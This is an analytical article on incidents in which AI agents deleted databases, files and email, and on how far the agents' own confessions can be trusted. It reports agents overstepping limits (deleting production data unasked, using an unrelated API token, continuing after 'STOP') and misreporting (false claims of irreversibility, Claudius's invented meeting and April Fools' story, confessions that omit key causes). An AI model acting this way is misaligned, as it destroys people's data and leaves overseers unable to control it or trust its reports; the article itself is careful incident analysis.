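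Masad gave Fast Company an interview, which ran under a headline that included the words "what really happened". *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* ("When AI deletes your database"), on blogs.ua.es, quotes the magazine's introduction, which describes the episode as "not a catastrophic software failure" and says that Replit was able to recover the data. The recovery is consistent with the other evidence about the rollback. The quoted introduction doesn't establish whether the database looked empty before the agent acted or which command did the damage. A postmortem with logs would have been most useful on those two points.

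Replit has since changed its product, so the agent's answer about rollback would now need a different correction. For most apps, the agent can now read production data only through a read-only copy. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback does not change the database unless the user chooses to include it, and even then it restores only the development database. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a separate feature that restores production data to a chosen moment, with seven days of history on the Core plan.

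If an agent told a customer today that a checkpoint rollback wouldn't restore the production database, it would therefore be right, although the data would probably still be recoverable. An agent that relied on the documentation from July 2025 would get this wrong, and might assure the customer that a rollback would restore everything.

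## Lost files: Gemini CLI in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

A few days after Lemkin got his database back, Google's Gemini CLI lost a folder of files on a user's own computer, where no hosting company kept earlier versions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to July 21, 2025. Gemini CLI is an agent that people run from the command line, where they control a computer by typing commands. The user was Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware. He called himself a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding", according to a Mashable report quoted by Slashdot.

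### The commands in order

Gupta's post about the loss is no longer online. Vanlightly summarizes the transcript in *Remediation*, and a Hacker News discussion, mirrored on a site called frontpage, quotes parts of it.

Gupta was comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code, using a test folder on his Windows computer. He asked Gemini to rename the folder it was working in and move everything inside it to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Gemini replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was in. It then ran `mkdir`, which creates a folder, to make the new one beside the old one.

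Next it ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk means every file in the current folder, and the two dots mean the folder one level up. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that this command moves files but not subfolders, which is probably why Gemini found subfolders still in place and tried to move them separately. Finally it listed the old folder, found it empty, and declared that stage complete.

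But the source folder would be empty whether the files had been moved or lost, and Gemini hadn't checked the destination. Gupta couldn't find the new folder on his desktop and asked Gemini to undo the move.

After several failed searches, Gemini wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." It said that a review of its commands "confirms my gross incompetence", that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently", and that the move commands had "sent your files to an unknown location". It called the result "an unacceptable, irreversible failure".

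### Five files with one name

Gupta published a more detailed explanation, in which the files were overwritten rather than moved to an unknown location. The Windows `move` command puts a file in the destination folder if that folder exists. If nothing with that name exists, the command renames the file to that name instead. Gupta hypothesized that `mkdir` had failed to create the folder, so Windows gave every file the same new name and each one overwrote the one before.

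Suppose the old folder held five files: notes.txt, plan.txt, budget.txt, logo.png and app.py. The first move puts notes.txt one level up and renames it "anuraag_xyz project". The second gives plan.txt the same name, which overwrites the notes. The budget then replaces the plan, and the logo replaces the budget. After the fifth move, only the contents of app.py survive, under a name that doesn't identify the file as a program.

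Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool worked and had used AI to analyze the problem and write it up. A WinBuzzer article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) says, without his caution, that the moves left only the last file and permanently deleted the rest. It doesn't mention anyone finding that last file.

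Commenters on Hacker News soon found problems with the hypothesis. Gupta's analysis cited Microsoft's official documentation for `move`, but that page doesn't describe the behavior he cited it for. According to the same page, the command asks for confirmation before overwriting a file unless it runs inside a batch script (a file of commands that Windows carries out in sequence). An agent may well run its commands through such a script, so the confirmation prompt doesn't rule out the hypothesis.

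The asterisk is a bigger problem because, according to Computer Hope's *Move command*, a user can supply a new filename only when moving a single file. One commenter wrote that Windows stops a command like Gemini's with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another said that Windows creates the missing folder and puts the files in it. The commenters contradict each other, but neither result would destroy any files.

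The outcome also depends on which program ran the commands. Gupta's transcript reportedly records a PowerShell session, and in PowerShell `move` is a shortcut for a different command, which by default does not overwrite an existing file. Gemini CLI may have passed its commands to the older Windows command prompt instead.

With the five files from the example, each explanation predicts a different result:

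| What Windows did | Left in the old folder | Left one level up |
|---|---|---|
| Gave each file the same name, overwriting the last | Nothing | One file |
| Refused to move several files to one name | All five files | Nothing new |
| Created the missing folder | Nothing | A folder with all five files |
| Reported result for Gupta's files | Nothing | Nothing new |

The reported result fits none of them. One commenter noticed that the output of Gemini's commands showed no leftover file or folder with the new name, and called this "the smoking gun" against Gupta's hypothesis. The hypothesis also explains only the loss of the files, because Windows doesn't normally let a folder replace a file. If a file already had the new name, the subfolders should have stayed where they were.

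Other commenters suspected Gemini CLI itself. It is supposed to work only inside the project folder, and the destination was outside it. One asked whether that restriction had made `mkdir` fail. Another guessed that the tool had removed the files from the old folder but couldn't write them to the destination. This would explain why both places were empty, but the commenter reported no test of it.

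Gupta filed a bug report on GitHub, and the AI Incident Database links to what it calls a "purported record" of the full session. Commenters tried individual `move` commands on their own computers, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the whole sequence with Gupta's version of Gemini CLI. The program is open source, so someone could still try this. Until someone does, it remains unproved that `mkdir` failed, and nobody has shown where the files went.

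### What Gemini's confession was worth

Gemini was right that it couldn't find the files, since Gupta couldn't find them either. Its claim that `mkdir` failed is unverified, though the missing folder makes it plausible. Gupta's analysis also starts from a failed `mkdir`, but this adds little support because the AI that helped him had probably read the transcript, including Gemini's confession.

The confession's account of what happened next is weaker. In *Another AI fail. Letting AI write code and modify your file system*, a discussion on the Italian forum feddit.it, one commenter objected that the files' location couldn't be unknown, because the move commands specified it. The commenter also complained that people were repeating the explanation as though an agent that had just lost the files could be trusted to explain how.

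Gemini's two statements about the damage were also inconsistent. If the files were in an unknown place, they might still be found, so Gemini had no grounds for calling the loss irreversible. It said in the same message that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder. Like Replit's agent, it treated its own inability to recover the data as proof that nobody could.

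Another user on Hacker News quoted several apologies from a single Gemini coding session, including "I am beyond embarrassed" and "I have made another inexcusable error". Gemini was struggling to make changes and build the program without help, but that user had lost nothing comparable. If a model apologizes this way for ordinary coding errors, its use of "catastrophically" about Gupta's files is weak evidence of how serious the loss was.

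### The 614 folder links

In September 2026 Claude Code deleted far more files, and its user had a much clearer explanation. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") reports that a developer was repairing software for analyzing historical stock option data. He had told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of his eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a test area called the "mirror", which was supposed to keep the experiments away from his working files.

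The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links to other folders. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but stores only the address of another folder. Opening it shows the files at that address, so a project can appear to have a second copy of a large folder without using the extra disk space. Deleting a junction leaves the real folder untouched, but deleting a file inside the junction deletes the real file.

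A cleanup program often empties a folder by going into each subfolder and deleting its contents. To do this safely, it has to check whether each subfolder is a junction (a link to another folder) and, if so, remove the junction without following it. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes plus*, on the French site Developpez.com, attributes the loss to a script the agent wrote, which failed to recognize some junctions. The script followed them out of the mirror and deleted the developer's working files.

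InternetUA reports that the agent deleted about 55,550 files. It was supposed to delete roughly 7,300 of them. The other 48,218, about 87% of the total, belonged to the working copy, which the agent had instructions not to touch.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds. The script would have had to delete about 540 files a second, which is plausible for small files on a modern drive. The figures are consistent with each other, but they all come from the same user, so their consistency doesn't confirm that they are correct.

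The script also damaged the project's Git repository. InternetUA reports that the index, roughly a list of the files Git tracks, survived but the stored contents and history did not. Git could therefore still show thousands of filenames but couldn't restore the files. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("'I broke something'. Claude confessed after deleting 48 thousand files"; Antipov, 2026) also notes that the agent had deleted data that could have helped to undo the damage.

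After the deletion, the agent addressed the developer as Craig and told him to stop and read its message. It then said, "I broke something," which Fadilpašić (2026) used as a headline.

### Who has checked the explanation

An explanation based on junctions is much easier to test than one based on gross incompetence. Craig could count any junctions left in the mirror and see where they pointed. If the script had deleted working files that no junction led to, the explanation would be incomplete. Anyone with the script could also put a junction in an empty test folder, point it at a few worthless files, and run the cleanup. If those files disappeared, that would confirm that the script could do this kind of damage.

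Nobody seems to have published either test. The news reports of the loss rely on Craig's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. InternetUA suspects that the post was removed because it included a photo of his screen. If so, some of the technical explanation may have come directly from the agent's message in that photo, but it isn't clear which parts were Craig's own.

News outlets varied in how cautiously they reported the claim. TechRadar wrote that Claude Code had "allegedly" deleted the files, and the Developpez.com headline uses a French verb form for unconfirmed reports. SC Media UK's headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, states the cause as fact.

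The Reddit discussion drew more than 1,400 replies within five days. According to InternetUA, a bot that summarized the discussion said the community had concluded that Craig neglected basic development practices. People told him to push his code regularly to a remote copy such as GitHub. This criticism is about his backups and doesn't confirm how he lost the files. Others suggested file recovery software or the snapshots that Windows sometimes keeps. InternetUA doesn't report whether either worked, so the permanent loss of the files is unverified.

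The junction explanation is still more credible than Gemini's. It accounts for the main facts, including why a cleanup of the mirror reached files outside it, and programmers know this kind of bug well. Gemini's explanation didn't account for where Gupta's files went, and his own explanation of where they went conflicts with the reported output.

### Damage reported before anyone asked

Craig hadn't asked whether anything was wrong, so no leading question suggested the agent's admission. That removes one reason to doubt it. Replit's agent, by contrast, had confessed in nearly the same words Lemkin used to accuse it. Something in Craig's session probably alerted the agent, such as a count of deleted files far higher than it expected. An agent trained to report mistakes could also raise a false alarm, so an unprompted admission still needs checking.

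An early warning can also save data, because when Windows deletes a file, the contents often remain on the drive until something else overwrites them. The best advice may therefore be to stop using the computer. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user on Google's AI developer forum reports that the company's Antigravity agent gave him this advice after wiping his drive. The agent also expressed "infinite shame" and called itself "completely and absolutely stupid". An answer full of self-reproach can thus still be useful, but the part of Gemini's confession that people quoted gave Gupta no such advice.

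Claude Opus 5 also reported damage unasked in July 2026, after erasing the production database of a developer's personal website. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), the developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, to compare that structure with the project's saved history of changes. To do this, Prisma empties a disposable "shadow" database and rebuilds it from the history. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address instead, and Prisma reset all 22 tables. The agent first wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer's Reddit post confirms the loss. The explanation is supported by the complete disappearance of two tables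 that were missing from the out-of-date history, since a rebuild from that history would not have recreated them. "Destroyed" was accurate for the live database, but the developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources.

Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent made a similar admission to Nick Davidov, who had asked it to organize his wife's desktop. In a screenshot published by Futurism, it wrote, "I need to stop and be honest with you about something important". It said its script had run a delete command on a folder it took to be empty. Davidov says the command deleted nearly two decades of family memories. In a smaller case, a Hacker News user posted a transcript in which Claude deleted a whole file while trying to remove one unused function. Claude immediately wrote "Oops! I made a mistake" and restored the file without the user stepping in.

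According to most of these explanations, the agent thought that something valuable was disposable. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another example, in which the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted all of it. Its response included "Sorry, typo", while Gemini had used far stronger language about a test folder. A log can confirm much of this kind of explanation by showing which folder or database the command named, which is mostly what the user needs to know.

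These incidents don't show how often agents report damage they cause. Gemini first said it had succeeded, and admitted the failure only after Gupta noticed that his folder was missing. To measure the rate, researchers would need to collect logs from many sessions in which they already knew a command had caused damage, and count how often the agent mentioned it.

Claude gave a less informative admission to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, in a case reported on November 6, 2026. Baude had asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire*. Claude told him, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." The first sentence suggests that Baude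 had already complained. His account confirms that Claude deleted the files, which he later recovered through Dropbox, a service that keeps copies of a user's files online. "Carelessness" can't be tested as a motive, and it doesn't explain why renumbering pages involved deleting anything.

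## PocketOS and the written confession, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The company's founder, Crane, asked the agent why and posted its answer on X the next day. His post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, presented the answer as an admission that the agent had broken every safety rule it was given.

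Replit's agent had said it panicked. Cursor's agent instead quoted two of its rules and listed checks it had skipped, so more of its answer can be tested.

### Nine seconds on a Friday

The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a "credential mismatch". Crane doesn't explain the term, but it normally means that a password or key stored in one place doesn't match the one stored in another. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that holds a database's files, at the hosting company Railway. It needed an API token, a secret string that a program sends to prove it is authorized, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.

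The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send commands to the service. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and a volume ID, but didn't specify staging or production. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, and that the newest backup he could then restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

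The deletion happened on Friday, April 24. Crane's post, written the next day, says it happened "yesterday afternoon", and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives April 24. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) wrongly dates it to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. Crane wrote that he had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps. Some reports, including Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), instead mention a 30-hour outage.

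### "I guessed"

The agent's answer begins by quoting a rule, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and continues, "and that's exactly what I did". The agent wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging.

This is a claim about the agent's motive, but part of it can be tested. If the agent wrote, before it ran the command, that the deletion would affect only staging, then it had made that assumption before Crane asked about it. If it had looked up the volume and seen that production used it, the claim would be false. Crane's post includes the command and the agent's later answer, but nothing the agent wrote before the deletion. He also joined a Hacker News discussion of the incident, *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, as jeremyccrane. A reader there wanted to see the full transcript, but nobody seems to have published it, so the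 claim is unverified.

The word "guessed" may also have come from the rule. A model that has to explain a failure is quite likely to call it a guess if its context window contains an instruction never to guess. Crane doesn't give the exact wording of his question, and he may even have quoted the rule in it.

A more ordinary explanation is that the agent may have deleted the volume to fix a password mismatch. Some database programs save the password in the volume when they first start. If a developer later changes the password in the app's settings, the two no longer match, and deleting the volume lets the database start again with the new one. This is a quick repair on a test system with no valuable data. A Hacker News commenter who works for a service provider described agents as "overly eager to solve the problem" and resourceful at finding a command that lets them start over. If that is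 what happened here, the agent used a routine repair where it was dangerous, as Replit's agent may have done with `db:push`.

It is also unclear whether the agent deleted a staging volume. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, calls the deleted volume "a production volume". But when a Hacker News reader wrote that the agent had chosen to delete a staging volume and that this took out production too, Crane replied "Bingo". Another reader suggested that the staging and production databases were stored on one volume.

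Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is that volume in a specific environment. Another possibility, then, is that one volume had separate instances in staging and production under a single ID, and a command to delete the volume would have removed both. In either of these cases, the agent was right that it had misjudged which environments the command would affect. But if staging never used that volume, the agent deleted the wrong one, and its explanation is false. Railway's records should show which of these happened.

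### The checks it says it skipped

The agent wrote that it hadn't checked whether several environments shared the volume's ID, and hadn't read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments. The missing transcript would settle these claims about its actions too. If the agent got the ID by requesting a list of volumes from Railway's API, the reply may have shown which environments used each one. The agent must also have learned the `volumeDelete` command, either in training or from a page it read during the session. Reading that page wouldn't make its statement false, because the statement covers only documentation about environments.

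Reading more of Railway's documentation might not have prevented the deletion. Railway's API guide warned that the command "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". But a Hacker News reader quoted another Railway page, which said that customers can restore a deleted volume for up to 48 hours. An agent that read only the second page could reasonably have concluded that the deletion was safe to try.

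The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that `volumeDelete` is immediate and permanent, and that the window doesn't cover it. When Crane reported his loss, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". If Cooper expected a safeguard that wasn't there, an agent or a human engineer could easily have made the same mistake, even after some checking.

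The agent also wrote that Crane had never asked it to delete anything. This is probably true. Crane's instructions should have been in the agent's context window, and Crane, who had access to them, also says that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". Abdelwahab writes the same, but his statement adds little evidence because Railway wouldn't have seen Crane's instructions to Cursor.

### "Irreversible"

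The agent called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". On April 27 Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS was running again "with all their data". Both statements contradict the agent's claim that the deletion was irreversible.

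The agent's mistake was much more reasonable than the Replit agent's false claim about rollback, because Railway's API guide described the deletion as permanent. Abdelwahab confirms that a customer had no way to undo it. Railway restored the data from a "disaster backup", which it keeps at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Crane also thought his recent backups were gone, because the deletion had made them appear unavailable on Railway's website. The agent would have been more accurate if it had written that Crane couldn't reverse the deletion himself but Railway might be able to.

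The recovery also depended on how the data had been lost. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same help after a command had destroyed the tables inside a working database. According to the accepted answer, Railway's safeguard covers deleted volumes but can't reverse individual database commands unless the customer has made backups. If the Cursor agent had emptied PocketOS's tables instead of deleting the volume, "irreversible" might have been nearly right.

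In another case, a Hacker News user asked Railway's own agent to enlarge a database's volume, and the data disappeared. The agent wrote that the loss "may be permanent" because Railway volumes don't have automatic snapshots by default. This wording was more careful, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps disaster backups even for customers who haven't set up any, so the user might have had another way to recover the data.

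### Which rules did it break?

Crane wrote that the agent "enumerates the safety rules it was given and admits to violating every one", but it quoted only two rules. Its answer ends with four failings: it guessed instead of verifying, ran a destructive action without being asked, didn't understand what it was doing, and didn't read Railway's documentation. The first matches the rule against guessing, but the last two don't match any rule that Crane or the agent quoted.

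Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and his own project rules, but his post doesn't include the full set. Without it, nobody can check the agent's statement that "I violated every principle I was given". The statement is very likely an exaggeration, since a coding agent's instructions usually include many rules, such as those on formatting and editing files, that deleting a volume wouldn't break.

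The second rule was "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", with force pushes and hard resets as examples, "unless the user explicitly requests them". A force push overwrites the history in a shared copy of a project's code, and a hard reset discards changes that the programmer hasn't yet saved in Git. The agent ran neither of these, and Crane reports no other Git command. It sent a web request to a hosting company. The agent confessed to breaking the rule, although the rule, taken literally, didn't cover that request.

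The agent did say the rule applied because deleting a volume is "far worse than a force push". That is a fair argument about the rule's purpose. An employee told never to shred files without permission shouldn't assume they may burn down the archive.

The distinction still matters for preventing a repeat. If the agent ignored a plain ban on deleting databases, another ban would do little. If none of its rules mentioned databases or hosting, adding one that did would be an obvious improvement, though a weak one. The confession gives the impression that the agent ignored a plain ban, and later accounts strengthened that impression by dropping the word "git". Cyber Security News describes an instruction never to execute "destructive or irreversible commands without user approval", and Crane himself refers to Cursor's "don't run destructive operations" rule.

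The rule against guessing does apply, but it is hard to follow because a language model may be unable to reliably detect when it lacks the facts. One Hacker News reader suggested rerunning the task with a calmer version of the rule, telling the agent to base its claims on documentation or command output and to mark anything else as unknown. This test could show whether the wording contributed to the deletion, but nobody seems to have run it.

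### Is it a confession?

Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argues that a chatbot can't confess to anything, and that nobody should expect it to assign blame accurately for a serious mistake it has just taken part in. Several people on Hacker News also objected to the word "confession". Others defended Crane, saying that everyone understands what the word means here and that he was only showing that the agent had gone against its instructions. Euronews's headline called the text an apology, although the agent never said it was sorry.

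The name matters mainly because of the trust that comes with it. People tend to believe a confession because admitting to serious wrongdoing usually costs the person something. The agent had no job or reputation to lose, so its self-blame doesn't deserve the extra weight that an embarrassing admission by a company does. (Researchers also use "confession" for reports that they train models to write about their own misbehavior, which is a different thing.)

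One Hacker News reader thought the confession resembled the harsh comments programmers leave under stories like this, rewritten in the first person. This describes most of it well. The advice to verify first, read the documentation and ask before deleting anything would apply to almost any database loss, and a model could write it from a one-line summary of the incident. The remark about a volume ID shared across environments is more informative because it concerns a particular feature of Railway.

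Some readers suspected that Crane had made up the text, because spaces were missing after several periods and colons. They were missing where one would expect paragraph breaks and list items, so he probably lost the formatting when he copied the text.

### What the confession left out

Crane and Abdelwahab describe several conditions that allowed the agent's bad decision to cause the loss of a database. Its answer covers only that decision and the checks the agent skipped.

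| What contributed to the loss | In the agent's answer? | In Crane's post? | In Abdelwahab's post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume unasked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It used a token it had found in a file | No | Yes | Yes |
| The token gave access to the whole account | No | Yes | Yes |
| The API deleted the volume immediately | No | Yes | Yes |
| The volume's backups became unavailable too | No | Yes | Yes |
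| Cursor's guardrails didn't stop the request | No | Yes | No |
| PocketOS had no recent backup elsewhere | No | Yes, but not as its own mistake | No |

The most surprising omission is the token, because it was part of the command the agent had just run. The answer is incomplete even as a list of the agent's own faults. It leaves out that the agent used a credential someone had created for another purpose, which is arguably worse than failing to read the documentation.

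The agent's other omissions are easier to excuse, because it may have had no information about the dashboard's 48-hour window or Railway's offsite backups. Crane had also asked the agent why it did this, which invited an answer about its own conduct. Asking what had allowed one request to delete a production database might have produced a more useful answer.

Many engineering teams assume that people will keep making mistakes, so they write "blameless" postmortems about what allowed a mistake to do so much damage. A Hacker News commenter described the approach as planning for a team that will be "just as stupid tomorrow as we are today". By that standard, the agent's answer is a poor postmortem, because it implies that the remedy is for the agent to be more careful, and the agent's next session will normally start without any memory of this one.

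Railway's fixes would let Crane undo the deletion if the Cursor agent made the same guess today. Abdelwahab writes that the API now keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours, as the dashboard already did, and that Railway also delays deleting the backups. The company is reviewing how customers create tokens, to make the access each one gives obvious.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations, environments or resources, so each was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, though he conceded that the setup process made it easy to create an account-wide token by mistake. So Crane seems to have been wrong about environments and resources. He may well have been right about operations,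 because none of the tokens Abdelwahab listed is limited to a task such as managing domains.

Abdelwahab's admissions about the missing undo period and the confusing setup process are credible because they embarrass Railway. His claim that the agent bypassed Railway's protections by using a "legacy endpoint" is less convincing. The term suggests that customers no longer had reason to use the endpoint, but Railway's public API guide still included instructions for that command in mid-April.

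### Who got the blame

Crane recognized these causes despite the confession. He called Railway's failures "arguably worse than Cursor's" because they were built into the service and affected all its customers. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also reports that he blamed Railway more than Cursor. His post ends with demands for changes such as confirmation steps that an agent can't complete itself and backups stored away from the original data.

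Crane didn't list any mistakes by PocketOS. Readers on Hacker News pointed out that his company had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read, and had no recent copy of its data with another provider. Crane replied that the company "thought we had protected all API keys" and had trusted the backups of a widely used host. One commenter accused PocketOS of letting the agent take blame that belonged to the company. Gizmodo's writer said a confession this forceful would make him worry that the mistake had been his own.

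Shorter accounts often repeated the confession but left out the other causes. In June, *AI agents behaving badly*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, said that Cursor swore and then explained that it had ignored its guardrails. It didn't mention the token, Railway or the recovery, though PocketOS had got its data back weeks earlier. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) blames the agent for "misinterpreting a routine task" and doesn't mention Railway either. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* says the developer gave the model access to production, but Crane says he didn't know the token allowed it. The description in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* includes both the token's broad permissions and the recovery, though an automatic classification beneath it names AI as the main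 cause.

Short articles always leave things out, so we can't prove that the confession caused these omissions, though it is the most quotable part of the story.

Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, noted that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis and so isn't wholly reliable. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised taking the details "with a grain of salt" for the same reason. This warning applies to Crane's narrative as well as to the text he quotes. For example, both say that the agent wanted to fix a "credential mismatch", but Crane may have learned this from the agent, in which case his post doesn't independently confirm it.

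Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and neither company seems to have published one about the incident since. Cursor could help explain why nothing stopped the request. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that can block commands affecting production. A Hacker News commenter said Cursor asks for approval before running outside commands by default, but users can choose to always allow them. Crane doesn't say which setting PocketOS used. If someone there had switched approvals off, the agent could run the request without a person seeing it first. Otherwise, either someone approved the request or Cursor's software failed, and the agent mentioned neither in its confession.

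## False and missing memories: Anthropic's shop agent and an inbox agent

An agent that works for days or weeks produces far more text than fits in its context window, so the software around it needs another way to carry information forward. Many agents write notes to files and reread them later, and many also depend on the summaries that context compaction produces. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever a summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session.

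Both methods can mislead an agent that has to explain itself later, because a note can describe something that never happened and a summary can omit something that did. Suppose a travel company's agent notes that a customer agreed to a later flight, when she had only asked about one. If she later complains, the agent may answer that she agreed to the change, which matches its notes but is false. The agent has little reason to doubt the note, which looks like all the others in the file.

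### The shopkeeper in the blue blazer

In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment, which the company carried out with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing firm. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the chat service Slack. It also had a tool for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would have been too long for its context window.

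On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

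The next morning Claudius told customers it would deliver products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. According to a video transcript on Learning Library, when people said Claudius hadn't turned up, it claimed it had been there and they had missed it. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic security, though its email tool couldn't send real messages.

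Anthropic's published system prompt includes the sentence "You are a digital agent", so Claudius probably had a correct description of itself in its context window throughout. Other lines gave it a name, an email address and a "home office", which might have made it easier for the model to continue writing as if it were a human shopkeeper. Anthropic doesn't propose this as the cause.

### A meeting that never happened

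Claudius's notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security. According to the notes, Claudius learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fools' joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic writes that no such meeting occurred and that no part of the episode was an April Fools' joke. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in how the episode is explained, but a prank would have reflected better on the model, which would then have gone wrong only after someone tampered with it. The trouble also began on March 31, which fits an April Fools' prank poorly.

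The notes agreed with the explanation, but this adds very little support because the same model wrote both, probably within hours, and had the notes available when it talked to employees. A message from the security team or an entry in someone else's calendar would have been independent evidence.

An agent's notes can still be useful to an investigator. If the agent wrote down an explanation before anyone asked for one, it didn't make that explanation up in reply to the question. The investigator can also compare the note with what the agent says later to see whether its story changed, though the note itself may be wrong.

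It isn't clear where the idea of an April Fools' joke came from. Anthropic's report says that Claudius "eventually realized" what day it was, but in the video transcript, someone pointed it out. If a person mentioned April Fools' Day first, that person supplied most of the explanation and Claudius added only the meeting.

Anthropic could not explain what had triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It acknowledged that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive, such as telling Claudius it was communicating by email when it was using Slack. The company could have rerun the session from March 31 many times with different parts removed, but it reports no such test.

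The recovery isn't evidence that the explanation was true. The false explanation may have fixed the problem, because a model that reads in its notes that its strange behavior was a joke, now over, is likely to write as an ordinary shop agent again whether or not there was a joke.

### An agent told to ask first

Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 an agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. She then asked it to look through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to".

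The agent started clearing the inbox without asking. Willison reproduced Yue's posts with a description of her screenshots. One of the agent's commands carried the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 PM Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued. She ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

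Afterward she reminded the agent that she had asked it not to act without her approval, and asked, "do you remember that?" The agent answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. It wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" without showing her a plan or getting her OK.

Yue gave a different explanation on X. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that during the compaction the agent "lost my original instruction".

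### "Yes, I remember"

Yue's account and screenshots confirm what the agent said it did, although the figure of "hundreds" seems to come only from the agent. The agent also described its actions more precisely than some of the news coverage did. Tom's Hardware said in the headline of *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* that the agent erased data, but archived messages remain in the account, and email services usually keep trashed ones for a while.

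If compaction had removed the rule from the agent's context window, "I remember" is misleading. Most readers will take the two sentences together to mean that the agent had the rule available when it deleted the messages and disobeyed it, but it would have been working from a summary that didn't include the rule. Both sentences could still be true if read strictly, because "I remember" describes the moment of the reply, and an agent can violate a rule that isn't in its context window.

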